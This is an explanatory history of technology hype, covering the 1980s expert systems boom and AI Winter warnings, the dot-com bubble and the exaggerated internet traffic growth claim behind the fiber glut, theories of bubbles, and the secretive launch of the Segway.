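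### Warnings at the time

Early in the boom, in 1982, Fortune magazine described the "first-step fallacy," the mistake of thinking that a simple program that works must be a step toward a practical, intelligent machine. People who tried to go further had usually run into the combinatorial explosion, the runaway growth in possibilities that R1's task happened to avoid. The fallacy is tempting because simple systems often do improve a great deal, as R1 did, but progress on one task does not show that the same method will work on harder ones.

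In 1984 the same Fortune writer called expert systems the biggest technology craze since genetic engineering. The article predicted that they would improve on human experts only in applications that were "very specialized and very few." It also reported that two leading researchers, Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank, thought the programs relied mostly on 20-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical.

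That year researchers debated the danger in a panel at the field's conference in Austin, Texas, published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). Drew McDermott of Yale moderated, and R1's John McDermott was also on the panel. Drew McDermott asked the audience to imagine that within five years Japan's project had gone nowhere, every startup had failed and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. He said that some people called this the "AI Winter," so the term predates the panel, which popularized it. He thought the worst case unlikely, but wanted researchers to prevent it by "disciplining ourselves and educating the public."

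Schank, also of Yale, thought trouble would come through big business. Large companies were filling AI groups with people who had little training in the field. Schank expected that when these groups disappointed executives, the executives would complain to senior defense officials, who influenced research funding. John McDermott disagreed. He argued that people with mistaken expectations would become better informed and would keep supporting the research as long as some systems proved useful. Ron Ohlander of DARPA, the US military's research agency, expected a shakeout among the companies but enough successes to sustain interest.

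One audience member asked which expert systems other than R1 had succeeded, since R1 was "fast becoming ancient history." John McDermott named several but admitted he didn't know how much their owners used them or what they saved. He correctly predicted that the list would be much longer in a few years. Two years later Buchanan (1986), in *Expert systems*, listed about sixty in field tests or routine use.

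Ten years before Fenn drew the hype cycle, the market research firm INPUT (1985) wrote that people were certain to overrate expert systems at first and then undervalue them. Ada Lovelace had noticed the same tendency in the 19th century in reactions to Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer. INPUT was not sure which stage expert systems had reached, which an investor in 1985 would have needed to know.

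### Narrow products or thinking machines?

Muehlhauser, who reviewed the history of AI for the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, thinks the expert systems boom was mostly about programs that could do one specialized job well enough to sell. This was a more modest goal than in earlier decades, when Herbert Simon and Minsky predicted that machines would soon match human intelligence. Muehlhauser cites the AI historian Daniel Crevier, who remembered that in the early 1980s broad AI still seemed many years away, while programs that captured an expert's decisions on a narrow task seemed close. Fortune's 1982 article opened by comparing AI to the Industrial Revolution, but went on to describe how hard it was to get even simple programs to work. A collection of published forecasts of human-level AI contains only three from 1971 to 1992, all extrapolated from trends in computing power.

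The last piece of evidence is weaker than it looks. Muehlhauser himself warns that the collection may be heavily biased because most of its forecasts were easy for the compilers to find. The collection may also leave out people who believed in thinking machines but never published a date.

In Johnson's account of the Austin conference, John McCarthy, who had named the field, told him that understanding intelligence might take as long as genetics had taken to get from Mendel's peas to the structure of DNA, about a century. In the exhibition hall, however, a brochure advertised one program with the line "We've built a better brain." It then listed ordinary office benefits, such as shorter waits, smaller staffs and experts that never resign. Some buyers took the grander claims literally. Schank told the panel about a real estate developer who wanted to build an industrial park for expert-system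 companies and believed that the programs already contained everything a person knew.

Muehlhauser is probably right about what most companies thought they were buying and what researchers were predicting. His reading fits less well with the marketing or with Japan's plan for intelligent computers. It is also compatible with a very ambitious claim that did not depend on human-level AI. Time reported that Schorr, IBM's head of AI projects, proclaimed a "second wave" of computing that would automate decision making as the first wave had automated data processing. That would not have required general intelligence, but it would have required thousands of narrow programs covering much of what a company's specialists decided, and people to keep them all up to date.

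### Why the success did not spread

Extracting the rules was slow, because specialists can't simply list what they know. The R1 team learned most from showing specialists the program's mistakes and asking what it should have done instead. For two subtasks, the specialists insisted that they had explained everything, so the team wrote fixed procedures for them. The specialists had left things out, and the team later had to replace the procedures with rules.

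The rules then had to change as the company's products did. Polit, who worked on AI at Digital, wrote in *R1 and Beyond* (1984) that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. Digital's engineers needed about a year, and much help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could maintain R1 themselves. The company eventually set up a 14-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship to train people for this kind of work.

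*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that R1 had grown to 6,200 rules by 1987 and that about half of them changed every year, or about 12 every working day. The program still performed well, but changing it was getting harder, and Digital was rewriting it in a new language. Digital could afford this work because R1 saved so much money. The average expert system at DuPont saved $100,000 a year, too little to pay for a team that could do this much maintenance. Expert systems also did not learn from experience, so people had to make every change by hand. AI's later successes came largely from programs that learn from data.

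Demands from outside the original task caused further trouble. R1 always added the parts missing from an incomplete order, which was one of the main reasons for building it. But factories preferred to assemble what they could and ask the customer about the rest, so R1's diagrams were useless to them for about a fifth of orders. R1 also laid out cabinets in a straight line, regardless of the length of the customer's room. Its programmers dealt with these problems, and with large customers' special requirements, by adding about 250 rules in the second half of 1980, which a company without such programmers could not have done.

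Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, noted that the programs typically handled a single task and often did not indicate the limits of their knowledge. A user could therefore get a confident answer to a question the rules did not cover. *Time* reported that the computer scientist Terry Winograd worried about this kind of "patchwork rationality" in military systems because it could cut experts off from consequences they had not foreseen.

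The specialized hardware fared worse than the software. Most AI researchers wrote their programs in Lisp, a language that ran slowly on ordinary computers. MIT programmers designed a computer for it, the Lisp machine, and in 1980 founded two rival companies, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., to sell it. Phillips says the industry failed partly because its hardware was expensive, ordinary chips improved rapidly and manufacturers ignored the corporate shift to personal computers.

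A specialized machine's lead can disappear quickly. If a Lisp machine runs Lisp programs four times as fast as an ordinary workstation of the same price, and ordinary workstations double in speed every two years, the lead is gone after four years unless the Lisp machine has improved too. Its manufacturer has to pay for those improvements from sales to AI programmers alone, while makers of general-purpose computers can spread the cost over a much larger market. The machines worked, and many programmers admired them, but their makers had expected Lisp to need special hardware for longer than it did.

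### What became of the early systems

The best evidence on how long expert systems lasted comes from Gill's *Early Expert-Systems* (MIS Quarterly, 1995). Gill traced many of the commercial systems listed in a 1987 catalog by telephone and asked what had happened to each. By 1992, most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned, while about a third continued to thrive. Because the catalog predated these outcomes, the study largely avoided selection bias. The sample may still be too favorable, since the systems that could not be traced had probably done worse. Companies also abandon ordinary software, so these figures alone cannot show that expert systems were unusually short-lived.

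Gill found that the most important reasons systems fell out of use seemed to be managerial: users did not accept the system, its developers left, the handover to maintenance went badly, or the company's priorities changed. Technical or economic failure generally did not explain why they were abandoned. These findings are compatible with the view that rules were too rigid and costly, because a program whose rules need constant revision depends on the few people who understand them. Losing a developer therefore does far more damage to it than to a program that rarely changes.

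Computing departments, often the natural place to maintain these programs, were not keen either. *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?*, a Cutter Information Corp. newsletter's review of 1989, described corporate users as increasingly confident but most computing staff as still skeptical. By its own account, the newsletter used less than scientific methods, including asking vendors about their own sales and customers.

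Expert systems did work within narrow limits. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published records of 440 systems in use, many of which cut tasks from days to hours, minutes or seconds. But companies are more likely to publish their successes, and a system in use when an article appeared may not have lasted. If these systems fared like those Gill studied, only about 150 of them would have been thriving five years later.

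The commercial forecasts did much worse. Gill notes that the market was about a tenth of the predicted $4 billion, that many AI vendors failed or reorganized completely, and that major companies cut back or ended their work on expert systems. Schank had correctly predicted corporate disappointment. Most large companies tried the technology, as its promoters had predicted, but it did not automate decision making in general.

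These counts may miss some successes because people stopped calling them AI. Industry participants told Phillips that once a program worked, nobody used the term for it anymore. At the 1984 panel, a member of a four-person AI group at a large corporation said the group was already replacing "expert systems" with "knowledge systems" and trying to drop the word "AI" to keep expectations under control. A survey of expert systems could easily miss a program that still applied a specialist's rules under another name.

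## The dot-com boom and the extrapolation of early growth

During the internet boom of the late 1990s, investors assumed that early growth would continue, much as buyers of expert systems had assumed that success on one task would carry over to others. Internet traffic grew at an extraordinary rate for about two years, and executives, analysts and officials kept quoting that rate long after growth had slowed. The internet did spread to most of the population, but by then many of the companies that had built or bought based on the early numbers were bankrupt.

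### One company's number

In April 1998 *The Emerging Digital Economy*, a report for the US Commerce Department by Margherio, Henry and colleagues, stated that internet traffic "has been doubling every 100 days." The Associated Press repeated the claim and attributed it to the government. Others rounded the period to three months or lengthened it to four.

Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 12.6-fold in a year (2 to the power of 3.65, because a year contains 3.65 periods of 100 days). Over three years it grows about 2,000-fold, compared with 8-fold for traffic that doubles once a year. A company that built for the faster rate and got the slower one would then have about 250 times the capacity it needed.

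The Commerce Department took the number from a 1997 white paper by Inktomi, a software company. *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, a 2002 Wall Street Journal article by Dreazen, reports that the white paper quoted Michael O'Dell, chief scientist of UUNET, one of the largest carriers of internet traffic. Dreazen also looked at Federal Communications Commission reports that repeated the number, and found that UUNET's parent company, WorldCom, was the only source for both agencies. Hearing the number from two parts of the government gave people reason to trust it more, but both were repeating one estimate from a company that sold network capacity.

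Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at AT&T Labs who had doubted the number early on, later tried to find out what UUNET had meant by it. In *Historical query concerning the Internet bubble*, a message to a mailing list for network engineers, Odlyzko (2010) cited a May 2000 talk in which O'Dell said that UUNET's network capacity was doubling every four months. At the end of that year O'Dell wrote that capacity was growing eightfold a year while traffic only doubled. In a later message Odlyzko concluded that for most of the period from 1997 to 2001 UUNET's executives were talking only about the capacity of their own network. At a 1998 conference, another industry insider asked John Sidgmore, a WorldCom executive, about traffic and he answered about capacity, but neither seems to have noticed the difference.

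Not everyone on the mailing list agreed. Jessica Yu remembered the number as a statement about UUNET's own traffic over a limited period, and thought it unfair to assume anyone had meant to mislead the public. O'Dell and others remembered him saying "nine months," but Odlyzko knew of no document with that figure. Misunderstanding probably explains part of the story, but it doesn't explain why Kevin Boyne, UUNET's chief operating officer, told the Washington Post in September 2000 that internet *usage* had doubled every three months for five years.

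Capacity and traffic can grow at very different rates. In May 1998 JANET, the network that connects British universities, doubled the capacity of its link to the United States and announced that afternoon usage was already close to the new limit. *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) uses the daily figures to show that traffic had risen by less than a third, and that typical weekday use had fallen from about 58 percent of the link's capacity to about 34 percent.

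### What the measurements showed

Until the end of 1994 the US government paid for the internet's main backbone and measured it carefully. Its traffic roughly doubled every year, from 1 terabyte (a trillion bytes) a month in December 1990 to 16.3 in December 1994. Coffman and Odlyzko estimate that American backbones carried about 1,500 terabytes a month in December 1996. That 92-fold increase in two years meant traffic doubled about every 112 days, so the famous claim that it doubled every 100 days was nearly right for 1995 and 1996. But the growth came from a one-time change, as web browsers and flat monthly fees turned an academic network into a consumer service.

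Then growth fell back to its old rate. The right-hand column below shows what traffic would have been if it had kept doubling every 100 days.

| December | Coffman and Odlyzko's estimate (terabytes a month) | Doubling every 100 days from 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 240,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 37 million |

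By the end of 2000, the popular claim about internet traffic was too high by a factor of more than a thousand. The estimates are rough, because most carriers kept their traffic figures private, and Coffman and Odlyzko used "doubling" loosely for anything from 70 to 150 percent growth a year. The consulting firm RHK thought traffic was tripling every year. Even tripling produces only 27-fold growth in three years, so the estimates based on data differed from each other far less than they all differed from the popular claim.

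Nobody needed private data to see that something was wrong with the claim that Internet traffic was doubling every three months. At that rate, traffic grows 16-fold each year. In *Internet growth*, Odlyzko applied this rate to the traffic of late 1994 for the next six years. The resulting traffic would be enough for 500 million users to receive 1.5 million bits per second each, day and night. Most users at the time had modems that could manage 28,000 bits per second at best, and they were online for less than an hour a day.

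*The Emerging Digital Economy* included figures that allowed a similar check. It estimated that the number of internet users grew from under 40 million to over 100 million during 1997, or about 2.5-fold. For traffic to grow 12.6-fold, the average user would have had to generate five times as much as a year earlier, mostly over the same telephone modems. Sidgmore said in early 1998 that WorldCom's internet revenue was doubling each year and that the bandwidth of its internet links was growing tenfold. *The size and growth rate of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 1998) compared the two statements and noted that UUNET had not been cutting its prices.

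### Why nobody corrected it

Many engineers knew the claim was false. After the exchange on the mailing list, Odlyzko summarized what members had said there and in private. Those who had worked on large networks since the early 1990s were sure of it by the late 1990s. They could see how much traffic UUNET exchanged with their own networks and what equipment it was buying, and they recalled "rolling our eyes" at its announcements. Those who had joined later, or who worked at small internet providers, tended to believe the claim. One of them had seen traffic at a single business grow a thousandfold in two years and thought this was fairly normal. Small, new networks can grow that fast because they start from almost nothing, so they are a poor guide to the internet as a whole.

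Engineers who knew the growth figure was wrong had reasons to keep quiet. Genuity, a large carrier, decided not to dispute it publicly because customers might conclude that the company was losing market share. Some engineers didn't want to embarrass a colleague in front of outsiders. The figure also helped engineers get funding, since their bosses were unlikely to examine an expansion plan closely if they believed traffic was growing that fast.

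At the end of 2000, Odlyzko learned that managers of AT&T's internet service were telling customers that internet traffic was growing tenfold a year. They had not heard that two AT&T researchers had found it was only about doubling. He persuaded them, and was surprised that many looked disappointed. AT&T's own traffic was growing about fourfold a year, so the correction meant that its market share was doubling instead of collapsing, but the managers had lost a good argument for a bigger budget.

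### The fiber glut

Carriers responded to the forecasts by building more capacity. According to Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines*, companies around the world laid 100 million miles of optical fiber in the two years to mid-2001 and spent $35 billion on networks, but only about 5 percent of the fiber in the ground was active. In September 2002, Dreazen reported an estimate of 2.7 percent for the United States. By then, the price of bandwidth had fallen by an average of 65 percent a year for two years, to about an eighth of its earlier level, and most long-haul data carriers had filed for bankruptcy.

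Better equipment added to the excess capacity created by laying too much fiber. In a later talk, Odlyzko said that American long-distance fiber grew fivefold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001. Traffic that doubles every year grows 16-fold over four years, so on those figures alone the country should have run short of capacity. But the amount of data a strand can carry depends on the equipment at its ends, which improved very quickly. Odlyzko concluded that technology had met the demands of unrealistic business plans.

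The waste was also smaller than the low percentages suggest. Because digging is expensive and fiber is cheap, it makes sense for carriers to lay spare strands while the trench is open. The consulting firm TeleChoice studied 22 major American routes with the carriers' cooperation and found 63 percent of them at or near capacity, so it called the glut largely a myth, eWeek reported. This finding is consistent with the low percentages if TeleChoice counted only the capacity that carriers had equipped, while those percentages counted all the fiber in the ground. A carrier with dark strands on a busy route can add equipment without digging again. However, the collapse in prices suggests that supply was well ahead of demand, and the carriers that helped with the study had an interest in showing the opposite.

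It is harder to say how much of the crash to blame on one bad statistic. Dreazen quotes Odlyzko calling it "the clincher," the myth that justified the boom's other excesses. Kevin Werbach, a former FCC official, compared this to blaming the deaths of several sprinters on the man who fired the starting pistol, since nobody had forced the companies to build so many overlapping networks. Global Crossing's experience partly supports both views. The company planned its first transatlantic cable assuming that traffic would double every year, which was about right, but it still went bankrupt, partly because rivals who expected far faster growth built competing cables.

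Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the FCC, wrote in a book published in 2000 that data traffic had been doubling every 90 days in 1999. Two years later he reversed himself, telling the Wall Street Journal that there was "just no way there was enough traffic" to justify the networks.

### Why early growth does not reveal the ceiling

Traffic can keep growing long after the number of users levels off, because each person can always send more. A technology's early growth gives almost no information about its adoption ceiling, the largest share of possible users it ever reaches.

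The logistic curve, the usual formula for S-shaped adoption, shows why:

N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here N(t) is the share of people who use the technology at time t, K is the ceiling, r is the initial growth rate, t₀ is the time when adoption reaches half the ceiling, and e is about 2.718. The formula implies that the growth rate at any time is r × (1 − N/K). While N is tiny compared with K, the part in brackets is almost exactly 1, so the ceiling has hardly any effect. The growth rate falls to half its initial value only when adoption reaches half the ceiling.

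Suppose two technologies are each used by 0.67 percent of the population at the start, and both have an r of 0.5 a year, which means initial growth of about 65 percent annually. Everyone will eventually use the first, but only a tenth of the population will ever use the second.

| Years after the start | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67% | 0.67% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 4.7% | 3.5% |
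| 6 | 11.9% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 50% | 9.1% |
| 20 | 99.3% | 10% |

After two years, a survey of 2,500 people would find about 45 users of the first technology and 41 of the second, a difference smaller than the margin of error on either count. After four years, someone with a good survey could tell the two apart, but only if they already knew that r was 0.5. A technology with a ceiling of 100 percent and an r of 0.42 would reach 1.5 percent after two years and 3.5 percent after four, almost the same as the one that stops at a tenth of the population. By year ten it would reach 31 percent, and the other would reach 9. Investors make most of their decisions in the first few years shown in the table.

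Extrapolating growth without a ceiling soon gives absurd results. The number of modems in the United States grew about 60 percent a year between 1965 and 1970, to more than 150,000. Coffman and Odlyzko calculate that at the same rate Americans would have owned about 200 billion modems by the end of 2000, or roughly 700 each. Forecasters around 1970 instead predicted growth of 25 to 30 percent a year, which was about right for the decade. If the number of internet users had kept multiplying by 2.5 every year after 1997, it would have passed the population of the world by the end of 2002.

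Estimating a ceiling from current conditions can also produce forecasts that are too low. In 1997 just under 60 percent of American households had no personal computer, and most people who went online used one. A cautious forecaster might have put the ceiling for home internet use at 40 or 45 percent, which would have been far too low because computers became cheaper and other devices went online as well. Coffman and Odlyzko made a similar mistake in the paper that refuted the traffic claim, where they wrote that video calling did not appeal to people for person-to-person communication. Twenty years later most American adults had tried it.

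Comparisons of how quickly technologies first spread can also mislead. Margherio and colleagues wrote that radio took 38 years to reach 50 million people, television 13 and the internet four. Their endnotes show that the radio and television figures cover only the United States, while the internet figure covers the world. They also counted the internet's years from 1993, when an easy-to-use browser appeared, although the network was much older. The internet may well have spread faster than radio, but these figures exaggerate the difference.

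### Paying for growth

The traffic claim affected share prices well beyond the telephone industry. Odlyzko thought it helped send money into almost any internet company, because if a market grows 16-fold every year, the first company to enter may have an unbeatable lead and no price is too high. Under a strategy they called "get big fast," entrepreneurs sold at a loss to win customers, expecting costs to fall and profits to follow.

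Goldfarb and Kirsch report in *Bubbles and Crashes* that shares of eToys, an online toy store, traded at $86 in February 2000. That price valued the company at $7.7 billion, 35 percent more than Toys "R" Us, the leading chain of toy stores. eToys had sold $30 million worth of toys in 1999, as much as Toys "R" Us sold in a single day. Toys "R" Us made a profit of $376 million that year, while eToys was deliberately losing money to build its brand.

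To justify its market value at the same ratio of value to sales as Toys "R" Us, eToys needed sales about 490 times as large as it had (365 × 1.35). Its chief executive, Toby Lenk, claimed that revenue was growing 40 percent a month, and at that rate eToys would have reached those sales in about a year and a half. If the growth had continued, eToys would have been selling ten times as much as Toys "R" Us six months later, and several hundred times as much a year after that. An investor who believed in the price had to assume that growth would continue for about 18 months, but didn't have to explain why it would then stop.

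By November 2000 the shares had fallen to $6.25. They later traded at nine cents, and eToys closed in March 2001.

Companies like eToys drove the whole market up. The Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy in technology companies, stood at 1,005 on the day in August 1995 when the browser company Netscape went public. It peaked at 5,132 on March 10, 2000, and closed at 1,185 on September 23, 2002, a fall of nearly 77 percent that wiped out $4.4 trillion. After inflation, it did not regain its peak until January 2018. An index of 400 dot-com stocks rose tenfold between the end of 1997 and March 2000, then lost 80 percent in nine months, which still left it at about twice its level at the end of 1997.

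Heavy traffic did not mean heavy profits either. In 2000 American internet backbones carried more than ten times as much data as the country's cell phones, but Coffman and Odlyzko estimate that internet connections brought in less than half as much revenue. Even successful companies like Amazon could not sustain their early growth. Amazon sold less than $16 million worth of books in 1996 and $148 million worth in 1997. If it had kept growing at that pace, its sales in 2000 would have exceeded $100 billion. Its actual sales that year were under $3 billion.

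### Four conditions for a bubble

The history of one crash cannot show what causes crashes. To avoid selection bias, Goldfarb and Kirsch chose major technologies without regard to whether they had produced bubbles. They built their theory on 58 innovations from 1850 to 1970, then tested it on 30 more recent ones, including the internet, laparoscopic surgery and liquid crystal displays. Some had bubbles and others, such as polyester and the laser, did not.

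Goldfarb and Kirsch identify four conditions that make a bubble more likely:

| Condition | In the dot-com boom | Where it was weak or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about who will profit, and how | Nobody knew how to turn website visits into profit | The telephone, once the Supreme Court had upheld Bell's patents |
| "Pure-play" companies, whose fortunes depend on the one technology and whose shares the public can buy | Netscape, eToys | Technologies developed inside large, diversified companies |
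| A story that gets many investors to believe the same thing | "Get big fast" | Bakelite, the first synthetic plastic |
| Novice investors | People trading online for the first time | Electric lighting in Cleveland |

The role of novices in the 1990s boom is well documented. Customers of E*Trade, an online broker, were more than seven times as likely to trade with borrowed money as customers of the traditional broker Merrill Lynch. Venture capitalists with less than five years in the business made about 10 percent of venture investments in the early 1990s and 40 percent in 2000. Younger fund managers bought more technology stocks than their older colleagues. The founders of internet companies were also novices, since no one had built such a company before.

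The best example is electric lighting, which led to a bubble in London but not in Cleveland. In April 1879 Charles Brush lit a public square in Cleveland with twelve electric lamps. Wealthy local businessmen financed his company, mostly kept their shares and knew the people involved. Some dubious promoters tried to raise money from the public, apparently without much success. In London, a company set up to sell Brush's system in Britain helped set off a boom in electric shares in the spring of 1882. The London Stock Exchange listed small companies and settled trades every two weeks, so people could buy shares they couldn't afford and hope to sell them before payment was due. The boom collapsed that year. A bubble can also set back a technology that works. According to Goldfarb and Kirsch, the reaction to the boom, with help from the gas companies, produced a law that slowed the spread of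 electric lighting, and London lagged behind Paris and New York into the 1890s.

Part of the theory is true by definition, however. Goldfarb and Kirsch call any sharp rise and fall in prices a "boom and bust," and reserve "bubble" for those that came with an influx of novice investors and an identifiable story. Two of the theory's four conditions are therefore present in every bubble by definition. The theory is sounder when it addresses whether novices and stories make a *boom and bust* more likely, which is what an investor needs to know. The test on 30 newer technologies helps, because Goldfarb and Kirsch had fixed the theory beforehand. But they already knew how famous cases such as the internet had ended when they judged how strong each story had been and how inexperienced the investors were.

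A bubble is also weak evidence of whether the technology will spread. Shares in the Radio Corporation of America rose from $43 in January 1926 to $568 in September 1929 and fell to $15 in 1932. Investors in 1929 were right to expect great things of radio, but Goldfarb and Kirsch note that the shares, adjusted for dividends, did not regain their 1929 level until the 1960s. By then the company made most of its money from television.

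### Could sensible investors have done this?

Some economists think that stocks can boom and bust without anyone being foolish. Pastor and Veronesi (2006) built a mathematical model of this in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*. At first a new technology is a small part of the economy, and nobody knows how productive it will be. Investors can hold a little of it among many other assets, so the risk hardly matters. Good news raises expected profits, and the shares go up. As more good news comes in, it becomes likely that the whole economy will adopt the technology. Everyone's wealth then depends on it, and investors can no longer reduce the risk by spreading their money around. They demand a higher return for bearing that risk, so share prices fall.

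Good news about a technology could make a share price fall if it also raises the return investors want. Suppose that investors expect a share to pay $100 in ten years and want a return of 5 percent a year. They will pay about $61 for it. Then the technology does better than expected and they expect $130, but its risk now affects the whole economy, so they want 12 percent. They will pay only about $42, almost a third less.

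In this account, nobody could have predicted the fall because nobody yet knew whether the economy would adopt the technology. The pattern appears only in hindsight, among technologies that succeeded. Pastor and Veronesi found support for the model in American share prices during the spread of the railroads (1830–1861) and the internet (1992–2005).

Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, reran Pastor and Veronesi's model with the original code and found that the bubble depends on an artificial assumption. In the simple version of the model, the economy decides only once, on a fixed date, whether to adopt the technology. As that date approaches, one piece of good news can change the outlook from never adopting to adopting immediately, so the risk jumps and the share price drops. In the more realistic version, firms can adopt at any time. Each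 piece of good news then brings the expected adoption date a little closer. The risk rises gradually, and higher expected profits always outweigh it. With the model's standard settings, the share price climbs steadily and there is no bubble.

Pastor and Veronesi had said that the two versions behave alike, but for the realistic one they showed only the ratio of a company's market value to its book value, the value of its assets in its accounts. That ratio rises and falls, but it can fall while the share price is still rising, if the assets are growing faster than the price. Gutierrez and Ready did get a bubble from the realistic version under some extreme settings, which they consider implausible.

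If the model explained the dot-com crash, prices should have started to fall while profits were still improving. Gutierrez and Ready found that prices and profits fell together for the most highly priced Nasdaq companies. (In the AI boom, they add, both were still rising at the end of 2025.) They compared charts and did not run a formal statistical test, because nobody can observe how likely investors thought it was that the whole economy would adopt the internet. But the mismatch is large, and it counts heavily against this explanation of the crash.

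Investors may still have acted reasonably. Pastor and Veronesi argue separately that uncertainty about growth can by itself justify a high price, and Gutierrez and Ready do not refute this. A company whose profits are certain to grow 10 percent a year will earn 2.6 times as much in ten years. If it is equally likely to grow 20 percent a year or not at all, it will earn 3.6 times as much on average, because compounding adds far more in the good case than is lost in the bad one. On this view, a high price for eToys in early 2000 might have been a reasonable bet on a small chance of enormous success, and the price fell when bad news about profits arrived.

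That argument works better for one company than for all of them. If ten online shops are competing for a market that will support one, each might be worth a tenth of what the winner will be worth, but their prices should not add up to several times that amount. The argument also doesn't explain why inexperienced investors in particular were so keen. Goldfarb and Kirsch concede that a foolish investment and a reasonable bet that failed look the same afterward, but they can show that many of the buyers had no way to tell the difference.

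### Which of the five claims held

The internet worked, and it became affordable. By 2000 a home connection in the United States cost about $20 a month, although it was slow, and by the end of that year the country had around 150 million users. Use kept growing despite the crash, so if the crash was a trough in the hype cycle's sense, the trough was in share prices and investment.

Predictions about timing had a mixed record, and the more modest ones did better. In 1998 Margherio and colleagues wrote that some experts expected a billion internet users by 2005, which was roughly right. Nicholas Negroponte of MIT had suggested that the total could reach a billion as early as 2000, but there were at most about half a billion users that year. The claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days failed almost as soon as it became widely known.

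Predictions about which companies would win were the least accurate. WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt, and eToys lasted barely a year after it overtook Toys "R" Us, by Goldfarb and Kirsch's account. Amazon became one of the largest companies in the world with much the same "get big fast" strategy, so the strategy could work, but not for everyone who tried it. Lenk had also predicted that traditional retailers would soon disappear. Toys "R" Us did go bankrupt, but not until September 2017, and Goldfarb and Kirsch attribute its failure to competition from Amazon and from Walmart, which is a chain of very large stores.

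## The Segway and the demand that did not appear

Unlike investors in the dot-com boom, who extrapolated from real growth, the people who backed the Segway, a two-wheeled electric scooter, had no customers to extrapolate from, because its inventor, Dean Kamen, kept it secret until he unveiled it on television in December 2001. Some of them had led the internet boom. John Doerr's venture capital firm, Kleiner Perkins, had funded Netscape and Amazon, and it put $38 million into the Segway. Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Steve Jobs of Apple advised the company. Almost everyone who rode the machine was delighted, and its backers took that as a sign that the public would buy it.

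### How the machine worked

A Segway rider stands on a platform between two wheels and holds a handlebar. Leaning forward moves the rider's weight ahead of the wheels, so the platform starts to tip. Gyroscopes and other sensors detect the tilt, and a computer drives the wheels forward just fast enough to bring them back under the rider. The machine keeps rolling as long as the rider leans forward, and slows when the rider leans back. People balance a broomstick on an open palm in much the same way, by moving the hand in the direction the stick is falling.

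Kamen's company, DEKA, had developed the technology for a wheelchair that could climb stairs and rise onto two wheels. Kamen had also invented the first drug infusion pump, so investors had good reason to take him seriously as an engineer.

In December 2001, Time reported that the Segway had a top speed of 5 to 17 miles per hour, depending on the settings, could travel about 17 miles on level ground and weighed 65 or 80 pounds. Kamen expected to start selling a consumer model in a year or so for about $3,000. Institutions such as the US Postal Service would pay about $8,000 for a sturdier version.

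### The secret and the leak

Kamen feared that Honda or Ford would copy the machine and beat him to market. According to Slate's *This Is Going to Change the World* (2021), he hired only engineers who would join without knowing what they would build. His marketing staff could not do market research because they could not tell anyone what the product was. Kamen still leased a factory, where he planned to make 6,000 machines a week.

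Dan Kois, who wrote the Slate article, was working in 1999 as a literary agent with Steve Kemper, a journalist whom Kamen had invited to watch the project and write a book about it. Kemper told Kois the invention would change the world but he couldn't say what it was. "We've all heard that claim too many times," Kois replied. They eventually offered publishers a proposal, made up largely of their e-mails, that described the backers' excitement but left out the product. Harvard Business School Press bought the book for $250,000.

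The website Inside.com broke the story on January 9, 2001. Smith (2001), in *Let the hype Begin!*, copied it to a mailing list that day, including a subheading about an invention "bigger than PCs and the Internet." That went further than the article, in which Jobs and Doerr ranked the invention alongside the PC and the web, not above them. Within weeks people were guessing that it was a hovercraft or an antigravity device. The magazine Brill's Content later found that journalists had covered the story without speaking to Kamen or consulting the proposal, according to Writers Write's *Was the Media's Coverage of the IT Invention Overdone?*

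### Who predicted what

Kemper's proposal and his 2003 book, *Code Name Ginger*, are the main record of what the backers said in private. In *GINGER/IT INFO*, veryscarylarry (2001) posted what appears to be the full proposal on Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups. The copy is unofficial, but one scene matches a passage from the book almost word for word. Kemper wrote the proposal to sell a book, so he had reason to include the most excited remarks he had heard.

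Jobs made his best-known remark about the Segway in December 2000, at a meeting in a hotel near San Francisco's airport. Kamen had told the group not to force a big idea into a small market. Jobs said he wasn't worried, because "if enough people see the machine," nobody would have to persuade them to "architect cities around it. It'll just happen." He added that nobody had known how people would use PCs either.

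Inside.com printed the remark with its condition. Twelve days later, on WNYC's *It* (2001), the presenter Brooke Gladstone said that investors like Jobs were saying architects "will build cities around it." She left out the condition and wrongly described Jobs as an investor; Kamen had turned down his offer of $60 million. *Segway* (Wilson, 2012), a set of lecture slides on the company's mistakes, quotes Jobs as saying "Cities will be built around it."

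Restoring Jobs's condition that enough people see the machine does little to save the prediction, because millions did see it. He never said how many would be enough, so a determined defender could always answer that more people needed to see it.

The retellings also leave out Jobs's criticism of the product. When Doerr asked about the design at the same meeting, Jobs said, "I think it sucks!" He called the shape neither innovative nor elegant, told the executives they did not have a product yet and warned that they would "only get one shot at this." *Behind the scenes* (Elmer-DeWitt, 2008) quotes the exchange about the design from Kemper's book. Jobs still thought the idea was as important as the PC. The proposal contained both the praise and the criticism, but Inside.com reported only the praise.

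Bezos was more worried about the law. He told the executives, wrongly, that they would have "no problem selling it," and then raised a valid question: "are people going to be allowed to use it?"

Doerr's predictions also changed as they were retold. In the proposal, he had been certain that he would not live to see anything else as important as the World Wide Web, until he saw Ginger. By December 2001, Time had reported his view as "maybe bigger than the Internet." The headline of a recent article by Afifi-Sabet, *Quote of the day by venture capitalist John Doerr on the Segway*, quotes him as saying "It'll be bigger than the internet," but the full quotation below it begins "If [Kamen] gets what he wants." Afifi-Sabet attributes those words to the leaked proposal, but they are not in the copy on Usenet.

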